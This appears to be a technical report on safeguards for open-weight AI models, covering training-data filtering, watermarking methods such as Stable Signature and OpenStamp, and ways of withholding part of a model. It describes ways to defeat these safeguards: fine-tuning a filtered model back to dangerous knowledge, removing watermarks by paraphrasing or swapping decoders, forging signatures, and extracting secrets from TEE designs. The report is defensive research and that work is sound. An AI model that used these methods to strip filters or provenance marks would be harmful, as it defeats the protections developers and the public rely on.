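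| Model | Accuracy on the training questions | Accuracy on the 100 new questions | Updates to reach 60% on the training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, changed to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, changed to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

On the training questions, the change removed the filtered model's apparent resistance. But a model can raise that score by memorising answers, so the new questions test knowledge better. On those, the changed model closed 8.7 points of the 14.7-point gap between the filtered and unfiltered models. The remaining 6 points could be real or due to chance, because a score on 100 questions has a margin of error of several points and all three runs used the same 100.

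The comparison also lacks a run in which the unfiltered model learned faster. If a similar change had helped that model as much, it would have stayed ahead. The runs were short, at 293 updates of four questions each, and they used exam questions, whereas O'Brien and colleagues used thousands of scientific papers over 10,000 steps. Rosati and colleagues write that filtering may have "little to no tamper-resistance effect" once testers allow for such changes, but these runs can't establish that.

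Their mathematical point does not depend on the runs, and they describe it as a limit on guarantees, not on how useful filtering is. A developer who has removed every dangerous document still has to measure how quickly the model can learn that material from further training. The tests should include attackers who change the weights before they start training. Otherwise, the results may overstate how long the protection lasts.

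### Knowledge from the prompt

A filtered model can still use information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did little better than chance without the abstract but came close to the unfiltered model with it. This matters because many chatbots can now search the web and add what they find to the prompt.

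O'Brien and colleagues reply that a user who can find a document can also read it, so the model adds little. This is less reassuring when the user can find a technical paper but needs help to understand it. Adding circuit breakers to a filtered model made it much worse at answering questions from the abstracts, but none of the defences worked when the team first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract.

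For a hosted model, this weakness can be useful. The provider could train the model without the dangerous material and keep that material in a separate database, which the model could search only for users the provider trusts. Trusted researchers would get help with sensitive biology, while other users would get only the filtered model. The developer of an open-weight model can't restrict access this way, because anyone can attach any database to the model.

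The team also tried to go further than filtering by having a language model rewrite the biology papers with errors and adding the altered versions to the training data. This did not clearly improve on filtering, and it often raised the models' scores on the biology test, perhaps because even inaccurate texts made the models more familiar with the subject.

### Behaviour and overlapping knowledge

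Filtering works less well against toxic language or a willingness to help with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues cite two teams that removed toxic or harmful text from pretraining data and found that, after ordinary safety training, their models were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones. O'Brien's team also tested models from one of these teams and found that the filtered versions were not consistently harder to fine-tune into harmful behaviour.

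They suspect that the difference lies in how specific the knowledge is. A procedure in virology depends on precise facts that appear in relatively few documents, so removing those documents leaves a gap in what the model knows. Ordinary text is enough to teach a model to insult someone or agree to a request, and some exposure to toxic text may even help it recognise what to avoid. This hypothesis fits the available results. It is compatible with the partly robust models in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining* because filtering was only one of several changes to their training data. If it is right, filtering can do little about harassment or threats, which require no expertise.

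Even some technical subjects are hard to separate. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without harming defensive security work, since the same document may serve both. Glarou and Jaggi found a milder version of the problem. In their largest model, removing medical text increased the loss by 1.27 on medical questions, but also by 0.44 on biology questions. A developer who filtered computer security as broadly could lose many of the customers who most need the model.

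Casper and colleagues report that filtering out entire fields of science or engineering seems to produce more durable safeguards than filtering out niche topics. They also report that one attempt at filtering, for OpenAI's gpt-oss, was ineffective. Comparisons are difficult because developers rarely disclose how much data they removed. Filters also have to work in many languages, and a model may still be able to piece together dangerous knowledge from harmless documents. A developer may discover that a filter was inadequate only at the end of a long training run, and then have to start again.

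### Stable Diffusion 2.0

Image models were an early test of whether users would accept filtered training data. Stability AI removed nude and other sexual images from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, which it released in 2022. According to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*, company founder Emad Mostaque said this was to prevent child abuse. He wrote that a developer had to remove one or the other because "you can't have children and NSFW [sexual] content in an open model."

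Removing illegal images from the training data isn't enough. An image model can combine things it has learned separately, so it might produce abuse imagery without having trained on any. Removing all sexual images takes away one of the things it would combine, but it also removes lawful material that many users want.

Some users accused the company of censorship and of restricting artistic freedom. A community project called Unstable Diffusion planned to raise money for models without restrictions. Other users complained that prompts naming particular artists no longer worked and suspected that the company had removed those artists' pictures too. Mostaque denied this and attributed the change to a new version of CLIP, the network that links texts to pictures, whose training data contained fewer artists and celebrities. A provider that changes its training data for one reason can alter other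 abilities that users care about, and may have trouble convincing them that the change was unintended.

Mostaque told critics of the removal that they could fine-tune the model on sexual images themselves, and said that adding content to a model is much easier than taking it out. The Decoder reports that he compared the model to a pizza base, to which users could add their own toppings. A shortage of data may make it harder to teach a language model about weapons, but sexual images are easy to collect, so image models lack that protection.

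## Can a watermark survive when the user holds the model?

A developer who can't stop people from making harmful content with a released model may still want others to recognise that content later. A watermark can allow this, but whether it survives once users have the model depends on where the developer puts it.

The simplest place to add a watermark is the finished output. The original release of Stable Diffusion watermarked each image after generating it, and Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *The Stable Signature*, point out that a user could remove this step by disabling one line of the source code. Other methods add the mark during generation. *SERUM* (2026), for example, adds it to the random noise an image model starts from. Both kinds are external controls, so whoever runs the model can leave them out.

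The third option is to train or write the mark into the weights, so that the model produces marked output whatever software runs it. Casper and colleagues describe such marks as harder to tamper with. They usually imitate a watermark first designed for hosted models.

### A text watermark as a statistical test

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, designed a watermark that slightly changes how often a model uses certain words. A language model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. The watermarking program adds three steps for each token:

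1. It applies a secret rule to the previous token to pick a seemingly random share g of the vocabulary as "favoured".
2. It adds a fixed bonus, δ, to the score of every favoured token.
3. It converts the new scores into probabilities and draws the next token.

The bonus matters most when the model has several good options. Suppose two words each have a probability of 0.50 and only one is favoured. With δ = 2, the favoured word's probability rises to 0.88. But if a word that is not favoured has a probability of 0.99, and the only alternative is favoured, the first word's probability falls only to 0.93. The watermark therefore rarely forces a strange word into a sentence, but it is also hard to detect in predictable text such as simple computer code or a memorised passage.

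The detector does not need the model. Anyone who knows the secret rule can reconstruct which tokens were favoured at each position and count how many the text contains. A person who has never heard of the rule will use favoured tokens about as often as chance predicts, so in a text of T tokens the expected number is gT. The detector computes

z = (favoured count − gT) / √(T × g × (1 − g)),

which is the distance from the expected number in standard deviations. Take a text with T = 200, g = 0.25 and 90 favoured tokens. The expected number is 50 and the standard deviation is √37.5, or about 6.1, so z is about 6.5. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest flagging a text when z exceeds 4, which happens by chance for about one unmarked text in 30,000. Here that would take 75 favoured tokens.

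Longer texts are easier to detect, because z grows with the square root of the length. If 45% of tokens are favoured, as in the example, a 50-token text has a z of only 3.3, too low to be detected. In an experiment with g = 0.5 and texts of 200 tokens, Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected 98.4% of the marked texts. The texts they missed had mostly predictable wording.

Anyone who holds the weights can skip the three steps and draw tokens directly from the model's own probabilities, as Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*. They add that this also weakens watermarks on hosted models, because someone who wants unmarked text can switch to a good open-weight model.

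### Stable Signature: a decoder that signs its images

When an image model such as Stable Diffusion has finished a picture in its compressed format, a separate neural network, the decoder, turns the result into pixels. Stable Signature, the method of Fernandez and colleagues, changes only this decoder. The survey *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025) calls it the most representative method of marking images by fine-tuning the model. It works as follows:

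1. The developer trains two networks together. One hides a message of 48 bits (zeros and ones) in pictures, and the other, the extractor, reads the message even after someone has cropped or compressed the picture. The developer then discards the first network.
2. The developer chooses a 48-bit signature.
3. The developer fine-tunes the decoder until the extractor finds this signature in every picture.
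4. The developer releases the model with the new decoder and keeps the extractor and the old decoder private.

The third step minimises

L = L(message) + λ × L(image).

L(message) is high when the extractor reads the wrong bits, and L(image) is high when the picture looks different from the original decoder's version. Fine-tuning uses fewer than 500 images and takes about a minute on one graphics processor.

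Only someone with the extractor can detect the mark. An unmarked image matches about 24 of the 48 bits by chance. Fernandez and colleagues require at least 41 matches, which keeps the false alarm rate below one in a million. With a stricter limit of one in a billion, they detected 99% of unedited marked images, 84% after cropping each image to a tenth of its area, and 65% after cropping, brightening and compression together. The watermark hardly changed a standard measure of how realistic generated images look, and the differences between marked and unmarked images were very hard to see.

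*Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models* (2026) presents a later method that also trains the mark into the decoder. Stable Signature withstood simple image edits about as well as the watermark it was trained to copy, but it was less robust to combined edits than the later method was.

A provider can also put a different signature in each customer's copy of the model and use it to trace images to that customer. This would suit licensed on-site copies. In a simulation with 100,000 customers, Fernandez and colleagues identified the right one from a single unedited image 98% of the time. After the combined edits, this fell to 40%, but a customer who shared three such images would still be identified about 80% of the time. Everyone who downloads a public model receives the same file, so its signature identifies only the model.

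Two customers could try to hide by averaging the weights of their copies. The averaged model keeps the bits on which their signatures agree and produces random bits elsewhere. Two random signatures agree on about 24 of their 48 bits, so an image from the averaged model would match each customer's signature on about 36 bits, below the threshold of 41. The shared bits are still evidence, and Fernandez and colleagues suggest signatures designed to expose such cooperation.

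The team also tried to remove the signature by fine-tuning the decoder, and found it hard to do much damage without causing visible flaws in the pictures. This is encouraging, but the team was testing its own method, and such results have often not held up against independent attackers.

A more basic weakness is that the decoder is a separate part of the model. Fernandez and colleagues worked with a decoder that open-weight image generators already use. An unmarked version is therefore public, and users of those generators can swap it in however durable the signature is. To prevent this, a developer has to add the signature before the first release.

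### OpenStamp: a word preference stored in the last layer

For text, Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, store the bonus for favoured words in the weights. The last layer of a language model multiplies a list of numbers, h, which represents the text so far, by a large table of weights, U. The result, Uh, contains one score for each possible token. OpenStamp adds a second table, ΔW, to the first:

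(U + ΔW)h = Uh + ΔWh.

The term ΔWh is the bonus. The developer publishes only the sum of the two tables, so the user's program has no separate watermarking step to skip.

An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Let h = (2, 1), and let the weights be (0.5, 0.2) for "big" and (0.4, 0.4) for "large". Both words score 1.2, so they are equally likely. If the developer adds (0.3, 0.1) to the weights for "large", its score rises by 0.7 and its probability rises from 0.50 to 0.67. In a context where h = (−1, 2), the same change lowers the score by 0.1. Because the preference varies with the context, it is harder for outsiders to work out.

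Bakshi and colleagues build ΔW by multiplying three smaller tables. The first converts h into numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. The second uses these numbers to choose from a fixed set of favoured-word lists, usually blending several. The third contains the lists and adds the bonus. Sentences with the same meaning should lead to roughly the same list, so the mark has a better chance of surviving a paraphrase.

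The detector compares the marked model with the original. For each token in a text, it computes

log [p(marked) / p(original)],

where p is the probability that each model gives to that token, and takes the average. In the example, "large" contributes 0.29 and "big" −0.41. When the marked model chooses between the two words, the average is about 0.06. When the original model chooses, it is about −0.06. Over a few hundred tokens, such small differences add up to a clear signal.

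Only the developer can run this test, because it requires the original weights. If those weights are public, anyone can subtract them from the marked ones to find ΔW, or use them instead of the marked ones, so the method can't protect a model that the developer has already released. The developer could offer detection as an online service, but the service would have to run the model on every text. The test also has no fixed false alarm rate, because typical scores for unmarked text depend on who or what wrote it. The developer has to set a threshold from sample texts, and that threshold may not work for other kinds of writing.

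In tests on Llama-2-7B, Bakshi and colleagues detected at least 99.9% of watermarked texts. Three earlier methods detected between 45% and 87% at a similar quality of writing. The watermarked model's accuracy on three standard benchmarks was statistically indistinguishable from the original's.

### What happens when people modify the model

Most people who modify an open-weight model do it to fit the model on a smaller computer, fine-tune it for a task or merge it with another model, not to remove a watermark. Gloaguen and colleagues therefore tested whether watermarks survive these changes. They watermarked Llama-2-7B with several methods, modified it and generated 100 texts of 200 tokens with each version.

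In one method, distillation, the developer trains the model to imitate a copy of itself that runs with the favoured-word program. Another, GaussMark, adds small random numbers to some of the weights and detects them by their effect on the probability of a text. A third, Unremovable, gives each word a random bonus or penalty that stays the same in every context. A user can easily disable it because it needs an extra component that common language models don't have.

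The table shows the share of marked texts that the detectors still caught, at thresholds that also flag 5% of unmarked texts. A result near 5% would mean the mark had disappeared.

| Modification | Distilled favoured-word mark | GaussMark | Unremovable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Compression to 4 bits per weight | 98–99% | 95–97% | 98–99% |
| Even merge with the unmarked original | 50% | 68% | 93% |
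| Fine-tuning on mathematics, 2,500 steps | 55% | 66% | 51% |
| Fine-tuning on web text, 500 steps | 35% | 48% | 24% |
| Fine-tuning on web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 29% | 23% |

The watermarks mostly survived compression, and also the removal of half of the model's weights by methods designed to preserve its behaviour. Fine-tuning on general web text did the most damage. After 500 steps, detection fell to between 9% and 48% across all five watermarking methods in the study. Nobody was trying to remove the watermark in these tests, so a company that continues training a model on ordinary text could erase it without knowing it was there.

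The watermarks survived better under a lighter form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. After 500 such steps on web text, the detectors still caught 76% of texts with the distilled mark and 86% with GaussMark. The mark fades fastest in text on the subject used for fine-tuning. The mathematics row gives results for news-like text, and detection on mathematical text was significantly lower.

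Training the model on more marked text helps the watermark survive fine-tuning. Gloaguen and colleagues distilled the favoured-word mark into GPT-2, a small older model, with either 40 million or about 9 billion tokens. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics, the detector caught 48% of texts from the 40-million-token version and 81% from the 9-billion-token version, at a false alarm rate of 1%. It caught 91% of texts from a model trained from scratch on marked text. After fine-tuning on web text instead, the three rates were only 47%, 63% and 57%. Generating this much marked training text for a large model would also be expensive.

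OpenStamp appears more durable than the earlier methods in its developers' own tests. Compression had no measurable effect on detection. After fine-tuning on a set of instructions and answers, the detector still caught every marked news text, but only 70% of answers to new instructions. Bakshi and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on about 60 million tokens of web text, which weakened all the marks, but OpenStamp's least. However, they used the lighter form of fine-tuning, which had done much less damage than full fine-tuning in Gloaguen and colleagues' tests, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

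An attacker might discard OpenStamp's marked layer and train a new one. Bakshi and colleagues tried this with 800 million tokens of web text. The resulting model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts its text, was still 352, compared with 15 for the marked model. The new layer was useless, but this shows only that one crude approach takes a lot of training.

Merging is a common way to lose a watermark by accident. People combine the weights of several models to get the skills of each. Hugging Face hosts more than 40,000 merged models, according to *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an even merge with the unmarked original reduced GaussMark's detection rate from about 89% to 34%. This is lower than the 68% in the table, partly because the tests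 allowed a false-alarm rate of only 1%.

They propose to simulate merges while distilling the mark into the model. At every training step, the program temporarily computes

θ(merged) = α × θ + (1 − α) × θ₀,

where θ is the current weights, θ₀ is the unmarked original's weights and α is a random number between 0.1 and 1. It then adjusts θ so that the merged model imitates the watermarked one. TAR uses a similar idea to protect refusals, but with simulated fine-tuning in place of merging.

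This training raised detection after merges by 25 percentage points on average and by as much as 51, with no loss of quality before merging. When users fine-tuned the marked model for two different subjects and merged the results, the detector caught more texts from the merged model than from either of the fine-tuned ones. But fine-tuning alone reduced detection in the new subject from about 98% to between 15% and 25%, and in other subjects to between 28% and 40%. Scharff and colleagues have therefore made progress against merging, but their training does little for a model that users only fine-tune.

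### Removing the mark from one output

Someone who wants to hide the origin of a single text or picture can edit it without changing the model. Building the watermark into the weights doesn't prevent this, and the same edits work on outputs from hosted models.

Small edits usually don't remove the watermark from a long text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated the effect of edits on a 1,000-token text when half the vocabulary was favoured and the model had used only favoured tokens. An attacker who knew the secret rule could spoil 400 tokens by changing 200, because each token also determines which ones are favoured next. That would leave 600 favoured tokens and a z of 6.3, still well above the threshold. In general, the attacker would have to change about a quarter of the text.

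However, a language model can paraphrase a whole text in seconds. After paraphrasing, Bakshi and colleagues still detected OpenStamp's watermark in 91% of texts from Llama-2-7B and 79% from Mistral-7B, at a false alarm rate of 1%. The rates ranged from 41% to 72% for the three earlier methods that also put the watermark in the model's weights.

Fernandez and colleagues found that attackers generally had to distort an image strongly to erase its Stable Signature watermark. However, attackers who had the original generator's encoder and decoder could erase it and keep the image quality good. Those who obtained the extractor could erase it with even less distortion, and could also forge a signature on an unmarked image to incriminate another customer. The extractor therefore has to stay private, which means outsiders have to rely on the developer to check an image.

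A user can remove a watermark by editing each output or by altering the model once so that all later outputs are unmarked. If altering the model costs C and editing one output costs c, altering the model is cheaper for anyone who wants more than C/c outputs. If, for illustration, C is $30 and c is one cent, the threshold is 3,000 outputs. A spam campaign could exceed that in a day, but a student with one essay would not. Once somebody shares an altered copy, C falls to the cost of downloading it, and even the student may prefer to use that copy.

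### What a surviving watermark can do

A watermark identifies content after someone has made it. It does not stop a model from writing a threat or generating a sexual image of a real person. A social media company that checks uploads for the mark can label or block a marked image, but only on its own service, and the person who made the image still has it.

A good watermark's low false alarm rate is a major advantage for large services. Fernandez and colleagues compared Stable Signature with detectors that look for accidental traces of AI generation. The best one they knew of caught half of generated images while wrongly flagging 1% of real ones. On a service that receives a billion images a day, mostly real ones, that detector would raise about 10 million false alarms a day. Stable Signature, with a false alarm rate of one in a billion, would raise about one.

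The text results are less suited to accusing anyone. At a false alarm rate of 1%, a university that checked 10,000 essays students had written themselves would wrongly flag about 100. At 0.1%, it would wrongly flag about 10, and OpenStamp still detected nearly all unedited watermarked texts. But OpenStamp's false alarm rate can change with the kind of writing, so the university would need to test it on its own students' work first.

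Finding no watermark proves very little, because the text or image may come from a person, an unmarked model, or a marked model that somebody has modified. Nor does a watermark show that the developer approved of the content, since anyone with the weights can generate harmful text that carries it. A service that wants to recognise content from many models also needs access to each developer's detector, and with OpenStamp it would have to send every text to every developer.

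These limits matter for laws that require developers to mark AI-generated content, because a developer can mark everything its released model produces but cannot control what modified copies produce. A mark in the weights can also help researchers trace a modified model to its origin, even if some of its outputs are no longer detectable. Marks on content are most reliable when people use the model as released or only compress it. Many casual users probably do so, and some of them will post harmful or misleading images without thinking about whether the images can be traced.

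## Can the developer keep the control out of the user's reach?

A developer can stop users from removing a filter by withholding something they need to run the model, such as the weights, a few layers or a decryption key. The model is then no longer fully open. Casper and colleagues note that split, hardware-locked and encrypted models are not open-weight releases in the usual sense, because users cannot run the full model on their own. They discuss these arrangements as possible steps before an open release.

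### Hosted access and staged release

Hosting lets the developer withhold all the weights of a model of any size. An adversary has to steal the weights or imitate the model by training another on its answers. The imitation then runs without the provider's filter. Refael, Hakim and colleagues (2024), in *SLIP*, know of no rigorous defence against such copying, only improvised ones such as limiting the number of requests or adding noise to the answers. *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) proposes editing the reasoning that unauthorised users receive to make it less useful for training a copy, while authorised users get the original. It also suggests that providers may need to rely more on access control and monitoring.

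In a staged release, the developer widens access gradually, perhaps starting with a small group of testers, then offering hosted access to everyone, and publishing the weights last. At each stage, the developer can look for unexpected uses and improve its safeguards before taking a step it can't reverse. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes during 2019, starting with the smallest.

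Before releasing a model openly, a developer might offer customers fine-tuning access. Casper and colleagues argue that the developer will typically not want to restrict customers' training data at this stage, because it wants to observe the misuse that would follow an open release. But someone planning serious harm can wait until they can download the model and use it unobserved, so a trial without incidents is weak evidence about what such people would do.

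### Splitting the model between two computers

In a split deployment, the user's device does most of the computing, but the developer's server keeps a part that the model needs. Refael and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, designed SLIP to protect models from theft in this way. A layer of a language model multiplies its input, a list of numbers a, by a table of weights W. SLIP splits the tables of selected layers into two parts:

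W = W(private) + W(public).

The private part contains the few strongest patterns in the table, which take little computing but matter most to the result. The user receives the public part and all the layers that SLIP leaves whole. At each split layer, the two computers then work as follows:

1. The server adds random numbers r to the layer's input and sends a + r to the user's device.
2. The device multiplies this by W(public) and returns the result.
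3. The server subtracts W(public) × r, which it has calculated in advance, and adds W(private) × a. The total is W × a, the result the complete layer would have given.

For example, suppose a weight of 7 is split into a private 5 and a public 2, the input is 3, and the random number is 4. The server sends 3 + 4 = 7, and the device returns 2 × 7 = 14. The server subtracts 2 × 4 = 8 to get 6, then adds 5 × 3 = 15 to get 21, which is 7 × 3. The random number stops the user from learning the layer's true input and using it to work out the private weight.

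Refael and colleagues tested the split on GPT-2 Small, Phi-2 and Llama-2-7B. In each model, removing fewer than ten patterns from certain layers in a single block raised perplexity from around 10 to thousands, so the public part alone was useless. Fine-tuning the public part of Phi-2 to repair it restored only some of the lost performance, and less when the server kept more of the model.

They also prove that the exchange of messages reveals nothing useful about the private part, as long as the public part doesn't make the model easier to copy than its answers already do. The evidence for that condition is experimental. *SLIP-SEC* (2025) extends the formal theory and also defines security against users who break the rules of the exchange.

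A developer could add a filter to the server and stop cooperating when the filter flags a request. But the original proof assumes that the user's device follows the protocol. A dishonest user might show the filter a harmless request while sending the server intermediate numbers from a harmful one. So the filter would have to check those numbers, or the server would have to compute the last layer and check the answer before the user receives it.

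The size of the hidden part also matters. Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct small private portions of a model, and that nobody yet understands how much harder reconstruction becomes as the model or the hidden share of its weights grows. In *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) found that a large language model is not effectively protected by securing only its output layer, as earlier work had done with small models.

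Hiding more layers can add delay, because a language model has to pass through all its layers for every token. If an answer has T tokens and the model has s split layers, each with a round trip of t seconds, the added delay is

T × s × t.

With 500 tokens, ten split layers and 0.02 seconds per round trip (invented figures), the user waits an extra 100 seconds. A developer can reduce the delay by placing the split layers next to each other on the server, but the server still has to help generate every token.

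### Chips that run only an approved program

Some processors have a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose contents the computer's owner cannot read or change. According to *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), the hardware encrypts the memory, protects it against tampering and supports remote attestation, which lets a distant party check what is running inside. A developer could use this to tie a model to its filter:

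1. The developer encrypts the weights and gives the customer the encrypted file.
2. The customer's chip loads the program, including the filter, into the protected area. It then signs a report that contains a digital fingerprint of the program.
3. The developer's key server compares the fingerprint with the approved one and sends the decryption key only if they match.
4. The program decrypts the weights inside the protected area and runs the model there.

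If the customer deletes the filter, the fingerprint changes and the key never arrives, so the model is useless even though the customer owns the computer.

Encrypting the weights does not keep a filter in place without the protected area. *CryptoTensors* (2025) describes an encrypted file format for weights, with a remote server that issues keys and can enforce licence rules. This protects the weights if the file is stolen or leaked. But users need only an ordinary Python environment to decrypt them, so a customer with a valid key could copy the decrypted weights from the computer's memory and run them without a filter.

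With a protected chip, an adversary has to break into the hardware, find a fault in the approved program or obtain the key some other way. The main drawback is performance. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) write in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* that limits on memory and speed make it impractical to run an entire state-of-the-art model in a traditional protected area. Newer products from Intel, AMD, Arm and NVIDIA are beginning to remove these limits, but availability is still a problem.

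Many designs use a protected chip only for the secrets needed to make sense of the model's calculations, and leave the heavy calculations to an ordinary graphics processor. Saini and colleagues found a serious flaw in designs that save time by reusing a small set of random masks. They recovered the secrets of one layer of Llama-3 8B in about six minutes, and their attack also worked on models with 405 billion parameters. The attack works even if the protected chip is perfect, so better hardware would not stop it.

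Dividing the work is also risky when the protected model derives from a public one. *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026) explains that attackers can compare what they observe on the graphics processor with the public weights. A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model and wants to protect the result faces this risk.

Casper and colleagues expect hardware locking to help safety only in niche applications, because the specialised equipment is a barrier for many users and smaller developers. It seems best suited to licensed copies that customers such as hospitals and banks run on site, since they can afford the equipment and want to keep their data in-house.

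### Filters in a phone's operating system

Phones offer a simpler version of this arrangement. In 2025, Apple introduced a framework that lets apps send requests to a language model of about 3 billion parameters built into its operating systems. The framework checks the request and the answer, and the app receives an error if either fails the check. Apple offers a more permissive setting for tasks that transform existing text, such as summarising a news report about a crime. On supported Android phones, a system service called AICore runs Google's Gemini Nano and handles apps' requests to it.

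In both cases the app developer uses the model without handling its weights, so the company that makes the operating system decides how far an app can loosen the filter and can change the filter through a system update. Someone trying to get around the filter would have to trick it or break the phone's security.

But the filter covers only the built-in model. A phone's owner can install an app that includes its own small open-weight model. The filter gives many apps a reasonable default and saves their developers work, but it does little to stop a person who wants unfiltered output.

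### Weights that need a key

A developer can also publish weights that contain a hidden ability that only people with a key can use. El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, do this by rearranging weights. The published file works as an ordinary language model and gains the extra ability only when someone applies the key, a list of swaps for about 5% of the weights.

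Suppose a model with the weights 2 and 5 computes 2x + 5. If the key swaps the two weights, the same file computes 5x + 2. For x = 3, the public version gives 11 and the keyed version gives 17.

Swapping weights in a finished model would ruin it, so El Feghali and colleagues train both arrangements from the start. During pretraining, they update the movable weights only in the keyed arrangement, so the public arrangement comes to depend on the other weights. The developer then fine-tunes the movable weights on private data in the keyed arrangement, with a penalty for any change in the public model's behaviour.

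The researchers trained models with 180 million and 650 million parameters, using harmless abilities as stand-ins for dangerous ones. The larger model learned Spanish in its keyed arrangement, but its public arrangement did not improve at Spanish. The smaller model memorised 400 invented biographies and recalled all of them with the key and none without it. Pretraining both arrangements needed only about 5% more computing when the researchers trained the keyed one at every twentieth step. The public arrangement also needed about 6% more steps to match an ordinary model.

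Next, the researchers attacked the model that had memorised the biographies. They fine-tuned the public version on half of them, and it recalled none of the other half, even after 100 passes through the training half. Someone with part of the key also gained almost nothing until they had more than 90% of it. Earlier designs put a password in the prompt instead, and a few examples were enough to unlock them.

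However, when trained on half of the biographies, the public version learned them as quickly as a model that had never seen any biographies. The lock hides what is in the file, but it doesn't stop anyone from teaching the public model the same subject from other sources. At best, it protects as well as filtering the training data would, and it also lets trusted users have the full model.

El Feghali and colleagues tested only three kinds of attack, have not tested the method on large models, and offer no cryptographic proof. One test showed that the sizes of the weights partly reveal which ones the key moves, though not where they go, and a better attack might use this information.

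Managing the keys could be harder than designing the lock. The key for the 650-million-parameter model takes up about 13 kilobytes, and the calculated size for a 100-billion-parameter model is about 266 kilobytes. Keys this small are easy to distribute to trusted users and just as easy to leak. If one user posts a key online, everyone who has downloaded the weights can unlock them, and the developer cannot change the lock on existing copies.

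*SECNEURON* (2025) encrypts parts of a model separately, so that each customer can decrypt only the parts for authorised tasks. This limits what any one customer can leak, but customers can still copy the parts they have decrypted, like any other weights.

### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with numbers it cannot read. In a toy version, the secret key is a number k, and encrypting a message means adding k to it. The messages 2 and 3 become 2 + k and 3 + k. A computer that doesn't know k can add them to get 5 + 2k, and the owner of the key subtracts 2k to get 5. Real schemes are far more secure and also allow multiplication. After a certain number of multiplications, however, the computer has to refresh the encrypted numbers in a slow step called bootstrapping.

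Casper and colleagues write that existing systems are practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters. In 2026, researchers ran much larger models, but very slowly. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) speeds up the processing of encrypted prompts by dividing the work among several graphics processors. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) deals with generating the answer, and *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) also has the server choose each token without decrypting anything.

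| Source | Model | Encrypted work | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Processing a 128-token prompt | 21.6 to 41.2 seconds on eight graphics processors |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Generating one token, without choosing it | Under 100 seconds |
| Kanpak and Unat | GPT-2 Small | Generating one token, including the choice | 544 seconds on one graphics processor |

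GPT-2 Small has only about 124 million parameters, but at Kanpak and Unat's speed it would take about 15 hours to produce a 100-token answer, plus more than an hour to process the prompt. Each token took 544 seconds, of which roughly 395 were spent on 1,072 bootstraps of about 0.37 seconds each.

These systems are also designed to hide the user's prompt from the server, which holds the weights in readable form. To keep control of a filter, a developer would need to encrypt the weights instead. Casper and colleagues describe a possible arrangement in which the developer publishes an encrypted model and only the developer can encrypt requests for it. The answer would also come out encrypted, so the user would need the developer to decrypt it. The developer could filter both the request and the answer, but would have to read them.

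The user would then have neither privacy nor independence, and would have to pay for an enormous amount of computing. Encrypting the weights would probably make the calculation even slower, because multiplying two encrypted numbers takes an extra step that multiplying an encrypted number by a readable weight does not. For now, there seems to be little reason to choose this over hosted access.

The table compares the arrangements that someone has tested on language models.

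| Arrangement | What the developer withholds | What an adversary has to do | Largest model in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split deployment | Part of selected layers | Reconstruct the missing part, or imitate the model from its answers | 7 billion parameters |
| Trusted execution with outside processors | Secrets inside a protected chip | Break the chip, or recover the secrets from the outside calculations | 405 billion, in a successful attack |
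| Key-locked weights | A list of swaps | Obtain the list, or teach the public model from other data | 650 million |
| Homomorphic encryption | The secret key | Obtain the key, or imitate the model from its answers | 8 billion, with encrypted prompts and readable weights |

### Hiding a filter inside a program

Ideally, a developer could release a single program that computes the filtered output, F(G(x)), scrambled so thoroughly that nobody could separate the filter F from the model G. Cryptographers call this scrambling obfuscation. Under the strongest definition, anyone who has the scrambled program can learn only what they could learn by sending it inputs and reading the outputs.

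Barak, Goldreich and colleagues proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001) that no method can achieve this for every program. Their proof uses two small programs:

- Program C contains a secret password and a secret reply. It returns the reply if the input is the password, and 0 otherwise.
- Program D takes another program as its input. It runs that program on the password and outputs 1 if the result is the secret reply.

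Anyone who has the code of C, even scrambled, can give it to D and get a 1. A person who can only send inputs to C and D has no code to give to D and almost no chance of guessing the password, so to them C looks like a program that always returns 0. The code therefore reveals something that sending inputs does not. Scrambling cannot prevent this, because the scrambled code must still do what C does. Barak and colleagues then combine C and D into a single program that no method can obfuscate in this sense.

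The theorem rules out a universal tool that would give this guarantee for any model and any filter, but it does not show that obfuscation fails for every program. C and D are artificial, and the proof does not deal specifically with neural networks, so a method for some particular type of model could still exist.

The theorem also allows weaker guarantees. With indistinguishability obfuscation, nobody can tell which of two equally large programs with identical behaviour the developer started from. Cryptographers have shown how to achieve this under widely studied assumptions, but it doesn't by itself rule out extracting an unfiltered model.

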